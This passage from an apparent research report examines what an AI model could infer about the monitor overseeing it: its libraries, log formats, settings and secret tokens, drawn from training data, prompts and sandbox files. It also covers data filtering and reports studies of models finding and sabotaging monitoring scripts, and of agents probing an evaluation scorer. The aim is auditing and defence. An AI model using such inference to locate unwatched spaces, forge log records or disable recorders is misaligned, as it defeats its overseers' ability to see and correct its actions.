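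The variety among the 3,988 libraries may come more from the 1,832 repositories than from the agents' preferences. About 22% of the pull requests imported an external library, but only 1.3% added a new dependency, meaning a library that the project did not already require. So when an agent imported an external library, the project had probably already adopted it. Either way, the finding weakens the idea that a model can predict a monitor because related models wrote much of the code. If engineers set up a monitor and agents later wrote 80% of its lines, the engineers' choice of logger and parser would most likely remain.

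A monitor that an agent built from scratch would be easier to predict. Twist and Zhang found that much of the variety in new dependencies came from a few pull requests that set up entire projects and added many libraries at once. Even then, an engineer may have told the agent which libraries to use, and the prompts in the experiments on default choices deliberately left that out.

The same data roughly indicate how often agents use libraries suited to a monitor's work. Pydantic, which checks and serializes structured data, appeared in 279 pull requests, about 15% of the Python ones that imported any external library. The leading JSON library for C# and a logging library for Go each appeared in about 4% of the corresponding pull requests. Most of the pull requests had nothing to do with logs or serialization, so these percentages understate how often agents would choose these libraries when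 they needed one. Even a library among the ten most imported in its language can be absent from most of the code.

### What stays uncertain when the product is obvious

A model that has correctly guessed the product still has to guess the release and the settings. In Inspect, both affect how logs are stored. According to UK AISI, the compact binary log file became the default only with version 0.3.46. Version 0.3.206 added new compression and stopped storing repeated copies of messages, which made typical agent logs about ten times smaller. Inspect Scout, a companion tool for analysing transcripts, can read these condensed logs only in recent versions. UK AISI advises users to read logs through its software rather than parse the files directly, because the underlying format varies. Users can also change the log folder, choose the text format, leave out images, record every raw exchange with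 the model provider, and install other developers' extensions. Someone who had read every public page about Inspect would still not know which of these options a particular team had chosen.

Engineers often pin a library, fixing the version a project uses so that an update cannot break it. A pinned version may be years old, so a model that guesses the newest release it knows of can be wrong. Agents seem to do something similar. Twist and Zhang found that 75% of the dependencies agents added came with a version requirement, whereas earlier research found that models in conversation mentioned versions in only about 9% of library-related exchanges. Some of the agents' requirements allow a range of releases, so even the project's own list of dependencies may not show which one is running.

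Modified copies are harder still to identify. Engineers sometimes paste part of a library into their own code, or change a copy and stop following the original. In Black Duck's audits, 16% of open-source components did not show up in scans of package managers and dependency lists. The auditors found them only by matching fragments of code, analysing compiled programs or checking by hand. A laboratory that relies on its dependency lists could therefore be unaware of some components in its own monitor. A model that guessed the original library might be wrong about how the changed copy behaves, because the changes could have removed a known flaw or introduced a new one. If a laboratory designed its own record format, a model could not infer the field names or their order from popularity figures, though the code that reads and writes the format might still rely on common libraries.

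A monitor's release and settings are easier to guess than the number of possible combinations suggests, because many teams keep the defaults. Suppose a product has eight releases in use and four settings with two options each. If all 128 combinations were equally likely, a guess would be right less than 1% of the time. But if half of all teams run the newest release and each setting has an independent 80% chance of being at its default, guessing the newest release with default settings would be right about 20% of the time (0.5 × 0.8⁴). For a flaw that depends only on the release, that guess would be right half the time. An auditor estimating what a model could infer should therefore record which settings the team has changed, since the defaults of a well-documented product are largely public.

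## What training data tells a model, and whether filtering helps

A model can learn from its training data which libraries are popular. The data may also include descriptions of how engineers usually build monitors, a particular laboratory's statements about its own monitor and, if the laboratory trains on its internal files, the monitor's code. A laboratory could try to remove some of this text before training, but it has far more control over its own files than over what is on the internet.

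### Textbooks, announcements and internal files

A model learns how monitoring generally works from documentation, engineering blogs and research on AI oversight. This is enough for level three, because telemetry needs a format, a format needs a parser, and a large store of records needs an index. Research on oversight also helps at level two, because it describes what monitors commonly check, such as tool calls and written reasoning. From general knowledge alone, the model can only guess which specific product is in use, based on popularity.

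General knowledge about software goes out of date slowly. JSON has been common for about two decades, so a model whose training data is a year old is still right about what a parser does. But if a library came out after the model's training cutoff (the date of the newest text in its training data), the model has no reason to give that library any probability, however popular it has since become.

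A laboratory's papers, engineering posts and system cards (the reports that accompany new models) can be much more specific. They can establish what the monitor covers, and they sometimes name a product or a setting, as Anthropic's April 2026 account did. Job advertisements are weaker evidence, because one that mentions a certain database may also list several alternatives, or may describe a system the team hasn't built yet.

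Such statements start to go out of date once published. A model is unlikely to have read its own system card, because the laboratory writes the card about the finished model, so at best it has read about the monitoring of its predecessors. Suppose a laboratory has a 20% chance of replacing each component of its monitor in a given year. An 18-month-old description would still be right about any one component 72% of the time (0.8¹·⁵). If the replacements are independent, it would be right about all five components of a five-layer stack only 19% of the time. Version numbers change much faster. Incident reports can be especially misleading, because laboratories often change their monitoring after an incident, as Anthropic did after its models broke into outside systems.

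Internal files could reveal every level, including the sixth if an engineer left a key or a threshold in a configuration file. Organisations have an ordinary reason to train on such material, since a model that knows their systems is more helpful to their staff. *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) gives the example of an organisation that keeps fine-tuning a model on its proprietary documents to support employees.

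Transcripts are easier to overlook as a source of this information. When an agent works on the monitor's code, its transcript contains parts of that code. If the laboratory later trains on transcripts of successful internal work, the next model may learn how the monitor is built even if nobody added the monitor's repository to the training data. The notes that Claude Mythos Preview left for "the reviewer" may be a mild example of this.

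Internal files give a model the most recent knowledge it can get from training, but even this knowledge stops when training ends. It is also the easiest kind for a laboratory to prevent, because engineers can search the training data for the monitor's file names and other distinctive strings and leave out whatever they find.

### Combining facts from different documents

A model can sometimes combine facts that it learned separately, so no single document has to describe the whole monitor. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines out-of-context reasoning as reaching a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning when none of that reasoning appears in the context. The reasoning happens during training or inside the network as it produces an answer. In Evans's example, a model is asked who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. To answer immediately,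 it has to retrieve the year, 1989, and use it to retrieve the winner, Camilo José Cela. Similarly, a model might combine a post about the programming language that a laboratory's infrastructure team uses with a tutorial that recommends a logger for that language.

The early experiments used fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, chosen set of texts. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) credits Berglund and colleagues with introducing this kind of reasoning in 2023. They fine-tuned a model on descriptions of fictional chatbots, including one called Pangolin that speaks German. When they prompted the model as Pangolin, it replied in German. The model had learned to act on a description, which is one reason to think that documents about monitored AI systems could affect a model that never quotes them.

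*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could recover censored knowledge from hints that remain scattered across its training data. The researchers fine-tuned one model on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. It could then identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it, without any written reasoning. Models trained only on individual coin flips could determine whether the coin was biased. The researchers also found the ability unreliable, particularly when smaller models had to learn complex structures.

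The coin example is closer to the monitor case than the city example is, because no single flip reveals a bias. If thousands of training transcripts contained long outputs cut off at the same length, a model might learn a size limit that does not appear in any document. It is uncertain whether this happens in ordinary training, because the relevant examples would be a tiny fraction of the data in a full training run, whereas a fine-tuning set concentrates on one hidden fact.

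Later work has studied a wider range of inferences. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models fine-tuned to make risky choices could sometimes describe themselves as risk-taking. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) examines whether a model can use facts from earlier training to explain examples it sees later. It also discusses evidence that models absorb more from sources that later data confirm than from sources they contradict. If that holds in ordinary training, a laboratory's accurate posts about its monitor would teach a model more than a forum's wrong guesses, even if the guesses outnumbered the posts.

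But models often fail at these combinations. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a persistent gap in which models know two facts but fail a question that requires both. Sometimes the network retrieves the linking fact, such as the year 1989, but its later layers do not use it. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues tested simpler relations, such as inferring a < c from a < b and b < c, and found that performance changed with task complexity. These failures may be a poor guide to current models. Evans calls Ryan Greenblatt's recent blog posts on multi-step internal reasoning a notable update on past work and recommends reading them first.

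The gap appears mainly when a model answers without writing out its reasoning. A model that can write out its reasoning can recall the first fact, write it down, and use it to find the second. An auditor should therefore ask the model about its monitor both with and without written reasoning.

### Tests of what models know about their own situation

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and the circumstances it is running in. The standard test is Laine and colleagues' Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD, 2024), and several newer benchmarks borrow from it. *AwarenessBench* is the broadest of these, with 14,381 questions covering 15 abilities. The 18 models tested scored between 45.8 and 66.1 out of 100. On a shorter version of the test, the median model did better than the human participants only at telling training, evaluation and deployment apart.

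None of the benchmark's 15 abilities concerns monitoring software. Its situational section also covers cause and effect, planning and recognising misuse. The other tasks it takes from SAD test whether a model can recognise its own writing and choose plans that an AI system could carry out. An auditor therefore could not infer from a high score whether the model could name a log format.

Researchers have good practical reasons for concentrating on whether models can recognise tests. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model remarked so often that it was being tested. Even this narrower ability is hard to measure. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that the task itself can sometimes indicate a test. Certain risks arise only in high-stakes work that models probably do not yet do, so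 a model given such work has reason to suspect a test, however realistic the setting.

Memorisation is another problem. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) warns that a model may seem to recognise evaluations because it saw the benchmark during training. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) raises the same concern, and adds that models that describe their own behaviour accurately may be repeating learned responses. It also notes that SAD scores correlate moderately with MMLU scores, so SAD may partly measure general ability. It rates situational awareness "weakly implausible" overall, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as significant. The rating relies on studies from 2024 and 2025, so it may be out of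 date.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gives a reason to expect models to have little specific knowledge of their monitors by default. It argues that deployed models describe themselves in generic terms, and that nothing in training selects for an accurate self-model. When researchers ask models whether they would behave in various ways, the rates at which different models say yes are strongly correlated, while the part of their behaviour that is specific to each model is barely correlated. A model's account of its own monitor may be just as generic, roughly what any model would say about any monitor. But a model trained on records of how its own monitor works could presumably learn them like any other facts.

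Anthropic asked Mythos Preview about the weaknesses of its monitoring. That is still the closest thing to a test of what a model knows about its monitor, but it was one laboratory's informal check, not a benchmark.

### Should laboratories remove safety research?

In 2023 the AI researcher Beren Millidge proposed that laboratories keep models ignorant of the methods that might catch them. He argued that to deceive its developers, a misaligned model has to know that it is in training, what its overseers are looking for, how to tell a test from deployment, and roughly how tools that inspect its internal computation work. A model could learn most of this from the internet but could hardly deduce it from unrelated text, so removing the relevant documents from the training data would be an easy way to make deception harder.

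The simplest filter would leave out the main AI alignment forums and all machine-learning papers from the largest preprint repository. Millidge guessed that this would remove about 80% of the relevant material. He expected that dropping the forums, at least, would reduce general ability little, since they are a tiny part of a modern training set and developers already leave out other good text for legal reasons.

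Many researchers hope to use AI models to help with safety research, and a model that has never encountered the field would make a poor assistant. Millidge proposed training the model without this material, checking that it is safe, and only then fine-tuning a specialised assistant on alignment research. Even that assistant would not see the exact tests the laboratory uses to detect misalignment.

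This plan was more practical when a research assistant could be a separate, specialised model. Laboratories now give their agents engineering and research work that a model ignorant of machine learning could not do. Teaching the model the subject after a safety check would restore the knowledge in the model that most needs monitoring. A laboratory whose check was reliable enough to justify that step would also have less need to keep the model ignorant. A narrower filter is easier to defend. A laboratory could remove detailed accounts of particular detection methods and keep the rest of machine learning, though this would make the model somewhat less useful for research on those methods.

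Even the broad filter would hide little about the monitor's software stack. Alignment forums discuss what overseers might check and how judges might fail, so removing those forums from the training data could reduce knowledge at level two and perhaps some knowledge of weaknesses that all AI judges share. But information about loggers, serializers and parsers is in programming manuals, public code and millions of programming questions and answers. A laboratory can't remove that material and still have a useful coding agent. Models commonly write their tool calls in JSON, so a model that knew nothing about the format would struggle to work as an agent.

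The only part of this knowledge specific to monitoring is that ordinary tools are used to watch AI systems, and a model could probably work that out. Anyone who knows what logging software does can guess that a system for recording agents' actions uses it. Blocking that inference would mean weakening the general reasoning that makes the model useful.

### What filtering experiments found

Filtering can still work well for some kinds of knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. They tried to keep the models from learning about biological weapons, and tested this with questions about dual-use biology. Their pipeline flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list. The strong filter removed all the flagged documents, which were 8.42% of the documents in the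 main training set. A gentler version used a small classifier to choose which flagged documents to restore in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

The filtered models scored at about chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately, and they showed no clear loss of other abilities. After O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology over 10,000 steps, the models still had less knowledge of the subject than the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards that developers added after training had usually failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

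Millidge had also suggested, as a fallback, adding plausible but subtly wrong alignment text to mislead a misaligned model. O'Brien and colleagues tried a similar approach with biology documents that an AI model had rewritten to contain errors, and found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. Training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because it familiarised them with the vocabulary of the questions. This doesn't rule out misinformation as a defence, but it suggests that a laboratory trying to mislead a model about its monitor could accidentally teach it something true.

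Filtering had a modest effect in Anthropic's own experiment. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% without filtering to 30.8% with it. Random guessing would score 25%, so the paper's headline figure of a 33% relative reduction means that filtering removed 2.9 of the 8.7 percentage points above chance. Scores on ordinary knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. The unfiltered model knew little about the subject to begin with, so the experiment is weaker evidence than *Deep Ignorance* about removing well-established knowledge.

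Of the classifiers Chen and colleagues tried, a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on their labelled examples. It was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so they used it as a second check after a cheaper filter. Filtering with both slightly increased the trained model's hazardous knowledge instead of reducing it. They suspect that the labelled examples, which a model had written, differed too much from real web pages. A laboratory that filtered descriptions of monitoring could make the same mistake, and would find out only by training a model and testing its knowledge of monitoring.

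Most filters accept or reject whole documents, which is a problem when a long and useful page contains one revealing sentence. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They tried to make models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters ignorant of medicine while preserving related knowledge of biology. In one version, the model was not trained to predict the medical tokens but could still read them as context. The stronger version also replaced them with a placeholder.

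At 1.8 billion parameters, a model filtered with the stronger version predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both methods became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for filtering much larger models, although 1.8 billion parameters is still small. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse in biology and not measurably worse in more distant subjects.

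Rathi and Radford point out that a word such as "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security, depending on context. Terms used in monitoring are even harder to separate. The code that parses an agent's telemetry can be identical to the code that parses a customer's order, so a classifier may be unable to tell them apart from the text alone. The small loss in biology suggests that a filter aimed at monitoring software would cause most of its unintended losses in the neighbouring subject, ordinary programming.

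The closest test of Millidge's idea is in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which used blocklists to remove most discussion of AI systems, along with hostile portrayals of other intelligent machines, from the data for a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The lists flagged 9.30% of the main training data. In scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, this model chose the misaligned action 31% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained on unfiltered data. Average scores on seven general benchmarks fell only from 0.49 to 0.48, but none of the seven measured the ability to do machine-learning research, where the loss would matter most.

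Even for improving behaviour, filtering was less effective than adding examples of good behaviour. When Tice and colleagues kept the unfiltered data and added invented stories of AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, misaligned choices fell to 9%. The stories often described a system that considered a harmful action and rejected it, so not knowing about such actions may be a disadvantage. Tice and colleagues still see a role for filtering in special cases. They give the example of detailed discussions of how monitors read a model's reasoning, which could help a model infer when someone is watching, but they did not test this.

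None of these experiments filtered knowledge of monitoring software or measured what a model could infer about its monitor. An auditor could start by asking the filtered and unfiltered versions of the models that Tice and colleagues released the same questions about a mock monitor's components. Models of that size are weak, so the auditor could conclude little from finding no difference. Repeating the comparison at a larger scale would take a lot of computing, since each of their training runs took about 20,000 hours of processor time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists cost, errors and slow feedback among the general difficulties of experiments with training data.

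The best current guide to what filtering could hide is a hypothesis from O'Brien and colleagues that it works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents. Knowledge of common logging and parsing software is precise, but it comes from a very large share. A laboratory's statements about its own monitor fit the hypothesis much better, because they may amount to a few dozen pages plus the news articles and forum posts that repeat them. Those repetitions would need filtering too, since a few stray sentences may be enough for a model to learn from. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from short passages inside English documents. Leaving a detail out of the public version, as Anthropic did with the known gaps in its monitoring, is more reliable than trying to remove every copy later.

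Even a perfect filter would limit only what a model knows before it starts work. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and asked them with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract, as the unfiltered model did. Only an additional round of training, designed to disrupt a model's processing of the whole subject, prevented this, and it failed once the model was fine-tuned on biology. A laboratory could hardly use that defence for logs and parsers, because its agents need to understand the files they work on. An agent that has never read about its monitor's log format can still learn it from a configuration file left in its working directory.

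## What prompts, documents and the running environment reveal

A model's context is the text it can read while it works: the system prompt, tool descriptions, documents and earlier messages. Unlike training data, this text can be up to date and can describe the monitor in use. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the published system prompt for that model, includes a notice that Anthropic suspended access to two other Claude models in June 2026. This happened after Opus 5's training cutoff, so the notice is the model's only source for it. A sentence about a monitor's new log format would inform a model in the same way.

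### Disclosing a monitor without naming its software

Developers write a system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation, to shape the model's behaviour, so if it mentions monitoring, it usually mentions that monitoring happens or what it covers. A tool description explains what a tool does and what a call to it must contain. Some harnesses generate these descriptions from comments in the code, which can carry the internal name of a service into the model's context. Error messages are often the most specific of the three. Programmers write them to help each other find faults, so a message may include the name of the library that failed, its version and the place in the code where it stopped. One such message could take a model straight to level four or five.

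Most of this text concerns software other than the monitor, though. When a test suite crashes, the error reveals the libraries of the project the agent is working on. It reveals something about the monitor only if the monitor's capture code runs alongside the tool and its failures appear in the tool's output. Tool descriptions can also mislead, since one that asks for JSON shows how the harness receives calls, but the logging layer may convert the record to another format before sending it. JSON is the usual format for tool calls whatever the monitor uses, so a request for it is almost no evidence of the monitor's format (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

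The Opus 5 prompt shows that a developer can disclose several facts about monitoring without giving a product, version or log format. According to the prompt, Anthropic may send the model reminders "when a classifier fires" or when some other condition is met. The prompt lists six kinds of reminder, whose names suggest subjects such as cybersecurity and intellectual property. It also states that safeguards may have redirected a user's question to Opus 5 from a more capable model, and that they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. From this the model can learn that checks exist (level one), some of the subjects they cover (level two) and that one component is a classifier (level three). The 5% figure is at best a faint clue to level five, because it depends on what users ask as well as on how the classifier is set.

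Anthropic has practical reasons to include these passages. A user can type a fake reminder at the end of a message, so the prompt includes a warning to be careful with text that only claims to come from Anthropic. Users whose questions went to a different model may also want an explanation. A developer who removed every mention of monitoring would lose these benefits.

### An invented prompt, line by line

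Developers can also disclose far more than they intend. The lines below come from an invented prompt for a coding agent, and "Heronlog" is an invented logging product.

| Line | Instruction | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reviewers may read this session. | 1: a monitor exists |
| 2 | Ignore any start-up warning from Heronlog. | 4: the product |
| 3 | Print important results first, because the log keeps only the first 64 kilobytes. | 5: a setting |
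| 4 | Write dates in the form the JSON log uses, such as 2026-11-03. | 3: the kind of component |
| 5 | Your scratch notes are not recorded, so use them freely. | 2: what the monitor covers |
| 6 | If a tool asks for the log service's token, use the one below. | 6: a secret value |

A model can't infer from line 1 whether the reviewers are people or AI judges, or whether they read every session or one in a thousand. Line 5 is more useful to a model trying to hide something, because it identifies a place the monitor doesn't check. It is also a promise, so the laboratory should include it only if it is true.

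Line 3 reveals a setting but not the product it belongs to. A model can therefore have a level-five fact while still guessing at level four. Line 4 narrows the format to JSON, but every popular programming language has several JSON libraries, so the parser remains uncertain.

Line 2 doesn't prove that the monitor uses Heronlog, because Heronlog might belong to the project under repair rather than the monitor. Suppose the model initially gives Heronlog a 20% chance of being the monitor's logger, and that a line like this appears in 30% of prompts when the monitor uses Heronlog and in 5% when it doesn't, because the project sometimes uses it instead. The probability then rises to 60% (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, and 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.6). One careless sentence has tripled the probability, but a model that concluded the monitor uses Heronlog would still be wrong 40% of the time.

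Line 6 is the worst of the six disclosures. A monitor that met Kerckhoffs's principle would remain secure after the other five, but if the token in line 6 authenticates records, the model could use it to send false ones.

An engineer could have written each of these lines for an ordinary reason, but there is usually another way to get the same result. The harness can hide the start-up warning, convert the dates, and add the token to a call after the model has written it. "Print important results first" works just as well without the explanation. An auditor can check a real prompt the same way, by marking each line with a level and then asking whether the agent would do its task worse without that line. Lines 1 and 5 might stay if the laboratory wants to tell its models honestly when someone may be watching.

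### Secrecy and publication

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used software security guidance, advises developers in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to treat a system prompt as a secret or a security control. According to the guidance, a prompt can expose credentials, system architecture, internal rules such as a bank's transaction limit, content-filtering criteria, and the permissions of different users. Keeping the exact wording private helps only a little, because an attacker can work out many of the rules by sending messages and observing the replies. OWASP recommends keeping sensitive data in systems that the model cannot directly access, and enforcing permissions with ordinary, predictable software instead of instructions to the model.

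OWASP is mostly concerned with outsiders who extract a prompt from someone else's application. A monitored model already has its prompt, so the advice applies even more strongly to monitoring, where the laboratory might want to hide something from the model itself. One of OWASP's examples is a prompt that names the type of database behind a tool, which could help an attacker choose a suitable attack. Naming the monitor's database in the prompt would help a misaligned model in the same way. However, OWASP regards the underlying weakness as the real risk, and if the database can withstand the attack, learning its type does little harm.

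Laboratories disagree about whether to publish their system prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025), which compares five companies, credits Anthropic and xAI with publishing prompts for their chat products, and records no transparency on system prompts for the frontier systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison called Anthropic the only major laboratory to publish the prompts of its user-facing chat systems. He may have been discounting xAI's efforts. In July 2025 he had pointed out that a line xAI blamed in its retrospective for antisemitic output from its chatbot Grok did not appear in the published history of Grok's prompts. He recommended that xAI publish each new prompt automatically, because its manual process was clearly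 inadequate.

Anthropic publishes only part of what its models read. According to its *System prompts*, the company releases one version of the core prompt for each current model, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It doesn't publish the other versions, and the updates don't apply to developers who use its API. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, adds that Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for its agent products Claude Code and Claude Cowork. He also asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a conversation-ending tool that its published prompt doesn't mention. The model described detailed rules for the tool and said they came from extra blocks of text that depend on which features are switched on. The model's account of its own context could be wrong in places, but it fits an earlier report by Willison, cited by the Future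 of Life Institute, that the published prompts leave out the tool descriptions.

The published material largely omits agent prompts and tool descriptions, so it is a poor guide to what an agent can learn about its monitor. Someone auditing a monitor needs the full context exactly as the model receives it, including the parts that software adds at run time.

A running model can read its prompt even if the prompt is withheld from the public. Withholding it affects only outsiders and later models, which may encounter published prompts in their training data. Willison maintains a public, dated record of changes to Anthropic's prompts, so a future model could learn how the wording about safeguards changed between releases. It should learn little about the software as long as that wording is no more detailed than "a classifier fires".

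### Three deployments

A public chat model has the least evidence about its monitor. It can read its prompt, the user's messages and any search results, but in a plain chat it has no machine to examine. Most of its evidence is what the developer chose to write, which for Opus 5 reaches level three. A search could find a laboratory's posts from after the training cutoff, which may be more specific. For anything else, the model would have to guess from the popularity of different libraries.

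A coding agent in a sandbox has much more information. The sandbox is an isolated environment, often a container, where the agent can run commands without affecting other systems. The agent can read the project's files, see which software is installed and check its settings. Nearly all of this describes the project. If a customer's web application uses a certain logger, that is hardly evidence that the laboratory uses the same one to watch the agent. A model that confuses the two could become confident in the wrong answer. An auditor who builds mock monitors should therefore give the project and the monitor different components and see which ones the model names.

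The sandbox itself may also look like a test. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment. An agent that takes its sandbox for a test will probably expect someone to check its work, but that expectation is still only level one.

Some internal agents can read a laboratory's code repositories, design documents, incident reviews and deployment settings. If the monitor's repository is among them, the agent can look up the monitor's software stack directly. The dependency list names the libraries and often pins their versions, the settings files give the limits, and a design document explains why the team chose them. The repository may even contain level-six information if someone committed a key by mistake.

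If a model can read the monitor's dependency list, its permissions matter more than its ability to infer. Suppose that without access, a strong model would give the correct parser a probability of 40% and a weak one would give it 10%, for log scores of 1.3 and 3.3 bits. After reading the list, both might give it 99%, for a score of about 0.01 bits. Since access would remove the difference between the models, a laboratory would learn more about this deployment by checking which models can open the file than by measuring how well they guess.

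That check is hard because information about a monitor spreads. A shared dependency list may cover many projects, including the monitor. Engineers discuss outages in chat channels and paste error messages into tickets. An internal search tool may return excerpts from documents the agent couldn't open directly, if its index ignores the permissions on the originals. Agents may also share folders, so one with access to the monitor's code could leave a copy where another can read it.

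Where an agent's tasks need different levels of access, OWASP recommends using several agents and giving each the least privilege its task requires. For a monitor, this would mean that an agent repairing a data pipeline cannot read the monitor's repository, while the few agents that maintain the monitor can. This separation is difficult for a laboratory that keeps all its code in one large repository and wants agents to search across it. Because models write so much of the code, some agents will probably also have to work on the monitor itself, which they can't do without seeing how it works. Those agents have access to everything below level six, however carefully their prompts are written.

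### What the machine itself gives away

If any of the monitor's own code runs on the machine, it is the most informative thing there for an agent without access to the repositories. The agent can open a script and read which events it records, which libraries it loads and the format in which it sends the records. These details cover levels two to four. A compiled program is harder to read, but its name or the package that installed it may be enough to identify the product.

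Settings files and environment variables, which are named values that programs read when they start, can reveal how a monitor is configured even when it runs elsewhere. They may contain the address that receives the records, the maximum record size or the share of sessions the monitor samples. Engineers often build a new sandbox by copying an old one, so these values can remain long after a team has moved or replaced the software. A stale setting may mislead the model, but it may also accurately describe a monitor that still runs on other machines.

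Network settings determine which outside systems the sandbox can contact. If traffic has to pass through a proxy, an intermediary server, something may be filtering or recording it. Sometimes a server's name includes the name of the product that runs on it, which is a clear level-four disclosure. Restrictions alone are weak evidence of which monitoring product is in use, because laboratories limit network access from sandboxes to prevent accidents and attacks, whether or not they record the traffic.

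The number of these clues depends largely on where the capture layer, the program that does the recording, runs. It can run inside the sandbox, where it shares the agent's environment. It can also run outside the sandbox, either in the harness, on the host machine underneath the sandbox, or at the gateway through which network traffic leaves.

| Kind of clue | Capture inside the sandbox | Capture outside the sandbox |
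|---|---|---|
| Code | Program files, the running process and its libraries | None, unless engineers left an old copy behind |
| Configuration | Destination, record limits, sampling settings | Leftover files, or limits mentioned in a prompt |
| Network | A connection from the sandbox to a collector | A proxy or gateway that traffic must pass through |
| Effects on the work | Memory and disk space that the recorder uses | Shortened output, delays and blocked actions |

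Recording from inside the agent's environment is convenient because it captures files and processes as they appear to the agent. But an agent with enough privileges could read the recording program, and could also change or stop it.

Recording from outside the sandbox is easiest with containers. A container uses its host's kernel (the core of the operating system), so a program on the host can record which commands run in the container without placing a file in it. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a program on the host can record mostly disk and network activity. A recorder in the harness may miss other programs that a command starts, and a recorder at the gateway can't read encrypted traffic unless the sandbox is set up to allow it. A laboratory may therefore want several recorders, and may accept one inside the sandbox for the detail it provides.

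Moving the recorder out of the sandbox hides its code and most of its configuration from the model, but it doesn't change the prompt. If the instructions still include the line about Heronlog's start-up warning, the model can learn the product's name even if the sandbox contains no trace of the product.

### A test with monitoring scripts

In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models recognise a monitor inside their sandbox. They built 100 test items in which an agent's sandbox contained a main task and one or more monitoring scripts among the surrounding files. They asked each model whether a monitor was present and which file implemented it, and scored the two answers jointly.

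Huang and colleagues report an average score of 0.71, on a scale from 0 to 1, for situational awareness as a whole. This score combines the script task with a much larger set of 1,400 questions, in which models had to tell from sample inputs or logs whether they were in pretraining, fine-tuning, testing or deployment. Huang and colleagues give no separate score for the scripts. Since they weight the two tasks equally and neither score can exceed 1, the average for the scripts could be anything from 0.42 to 1.

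The paper concludes that most frontier systems readily recognise when they are being monitored. The script task supports the narrower claim that a model can pick out monitoring code when it has the code in front of it and is asked about it. The question itself raises the possibility of a monitor. As described, every sandbox contained at least one monitoring script, so a model that always answered yes would get the first part right every time. The second part is a better test, but its difficulty depends on how many other files there were and how plainly the scripts were named.

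None of this measures inference about a remote monitor. The models could read the scripts, so answering correctly required understanding code, an ordinary skill for a coding agent. A perfect score would show that inside capture is easy to find, but not whether the same models could name the parser at the far end of a one-way link. The 13 models also included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken, so current models may well do better at finding scripts.

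Huang and colleagues also measured sabotage, where models averaged only 0.21. One of the two tasks behind that score required models to interfere with the monitor's logs, program or permissions, and the other required them to make their own output misleading or unreadable to it. The researchers supplied the strategies, so the score reflects how willing and able models were to carry them out, not how often they would try unprompted. The gap between 0.71 and 0.21 offers some reassurance that finding a monitor doesn't automatically lead to disabling it, but it is weak support for leaving a recorder where an agent can modify it.

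Agents may also look for such information without being asked. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July seemed to do so mainly to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked.

An auditor could adapt the script test to measure inference by building each sandbox in three versions, with a recorder inside, a recorder outside, or no recorder. The prompts and project files would be identical in all three. The auditor would first note whether the model mentions a monitor on its own, then ask whether there is one and what it runs on. If a model reported a monitor in 70% of the sandboxes with an outside recorder and 68% of those with none, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.03, and the model would almost certainly be guessing. If the figures were 70% and 20%, the model would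 be detecting the outside recorder. Because the files are the same in both versions, the clue would have to come from the recorder's effect on the agent's work.

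## What blocks, delays and training updates reveal over a one-way link

A one-way link to a recorder outside the sandbox removes the most direct return signals, because no acknowledgement or error message can travel back along it. But any observable effect the recorder has on the agent's work is also a return signal. Laboratories usually want monitoring to lead to interventions, such as stopping a dangerous action, pausing a run or correcting the next model, and these reach the model by routes that bypass the link.

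### What a reply is worth

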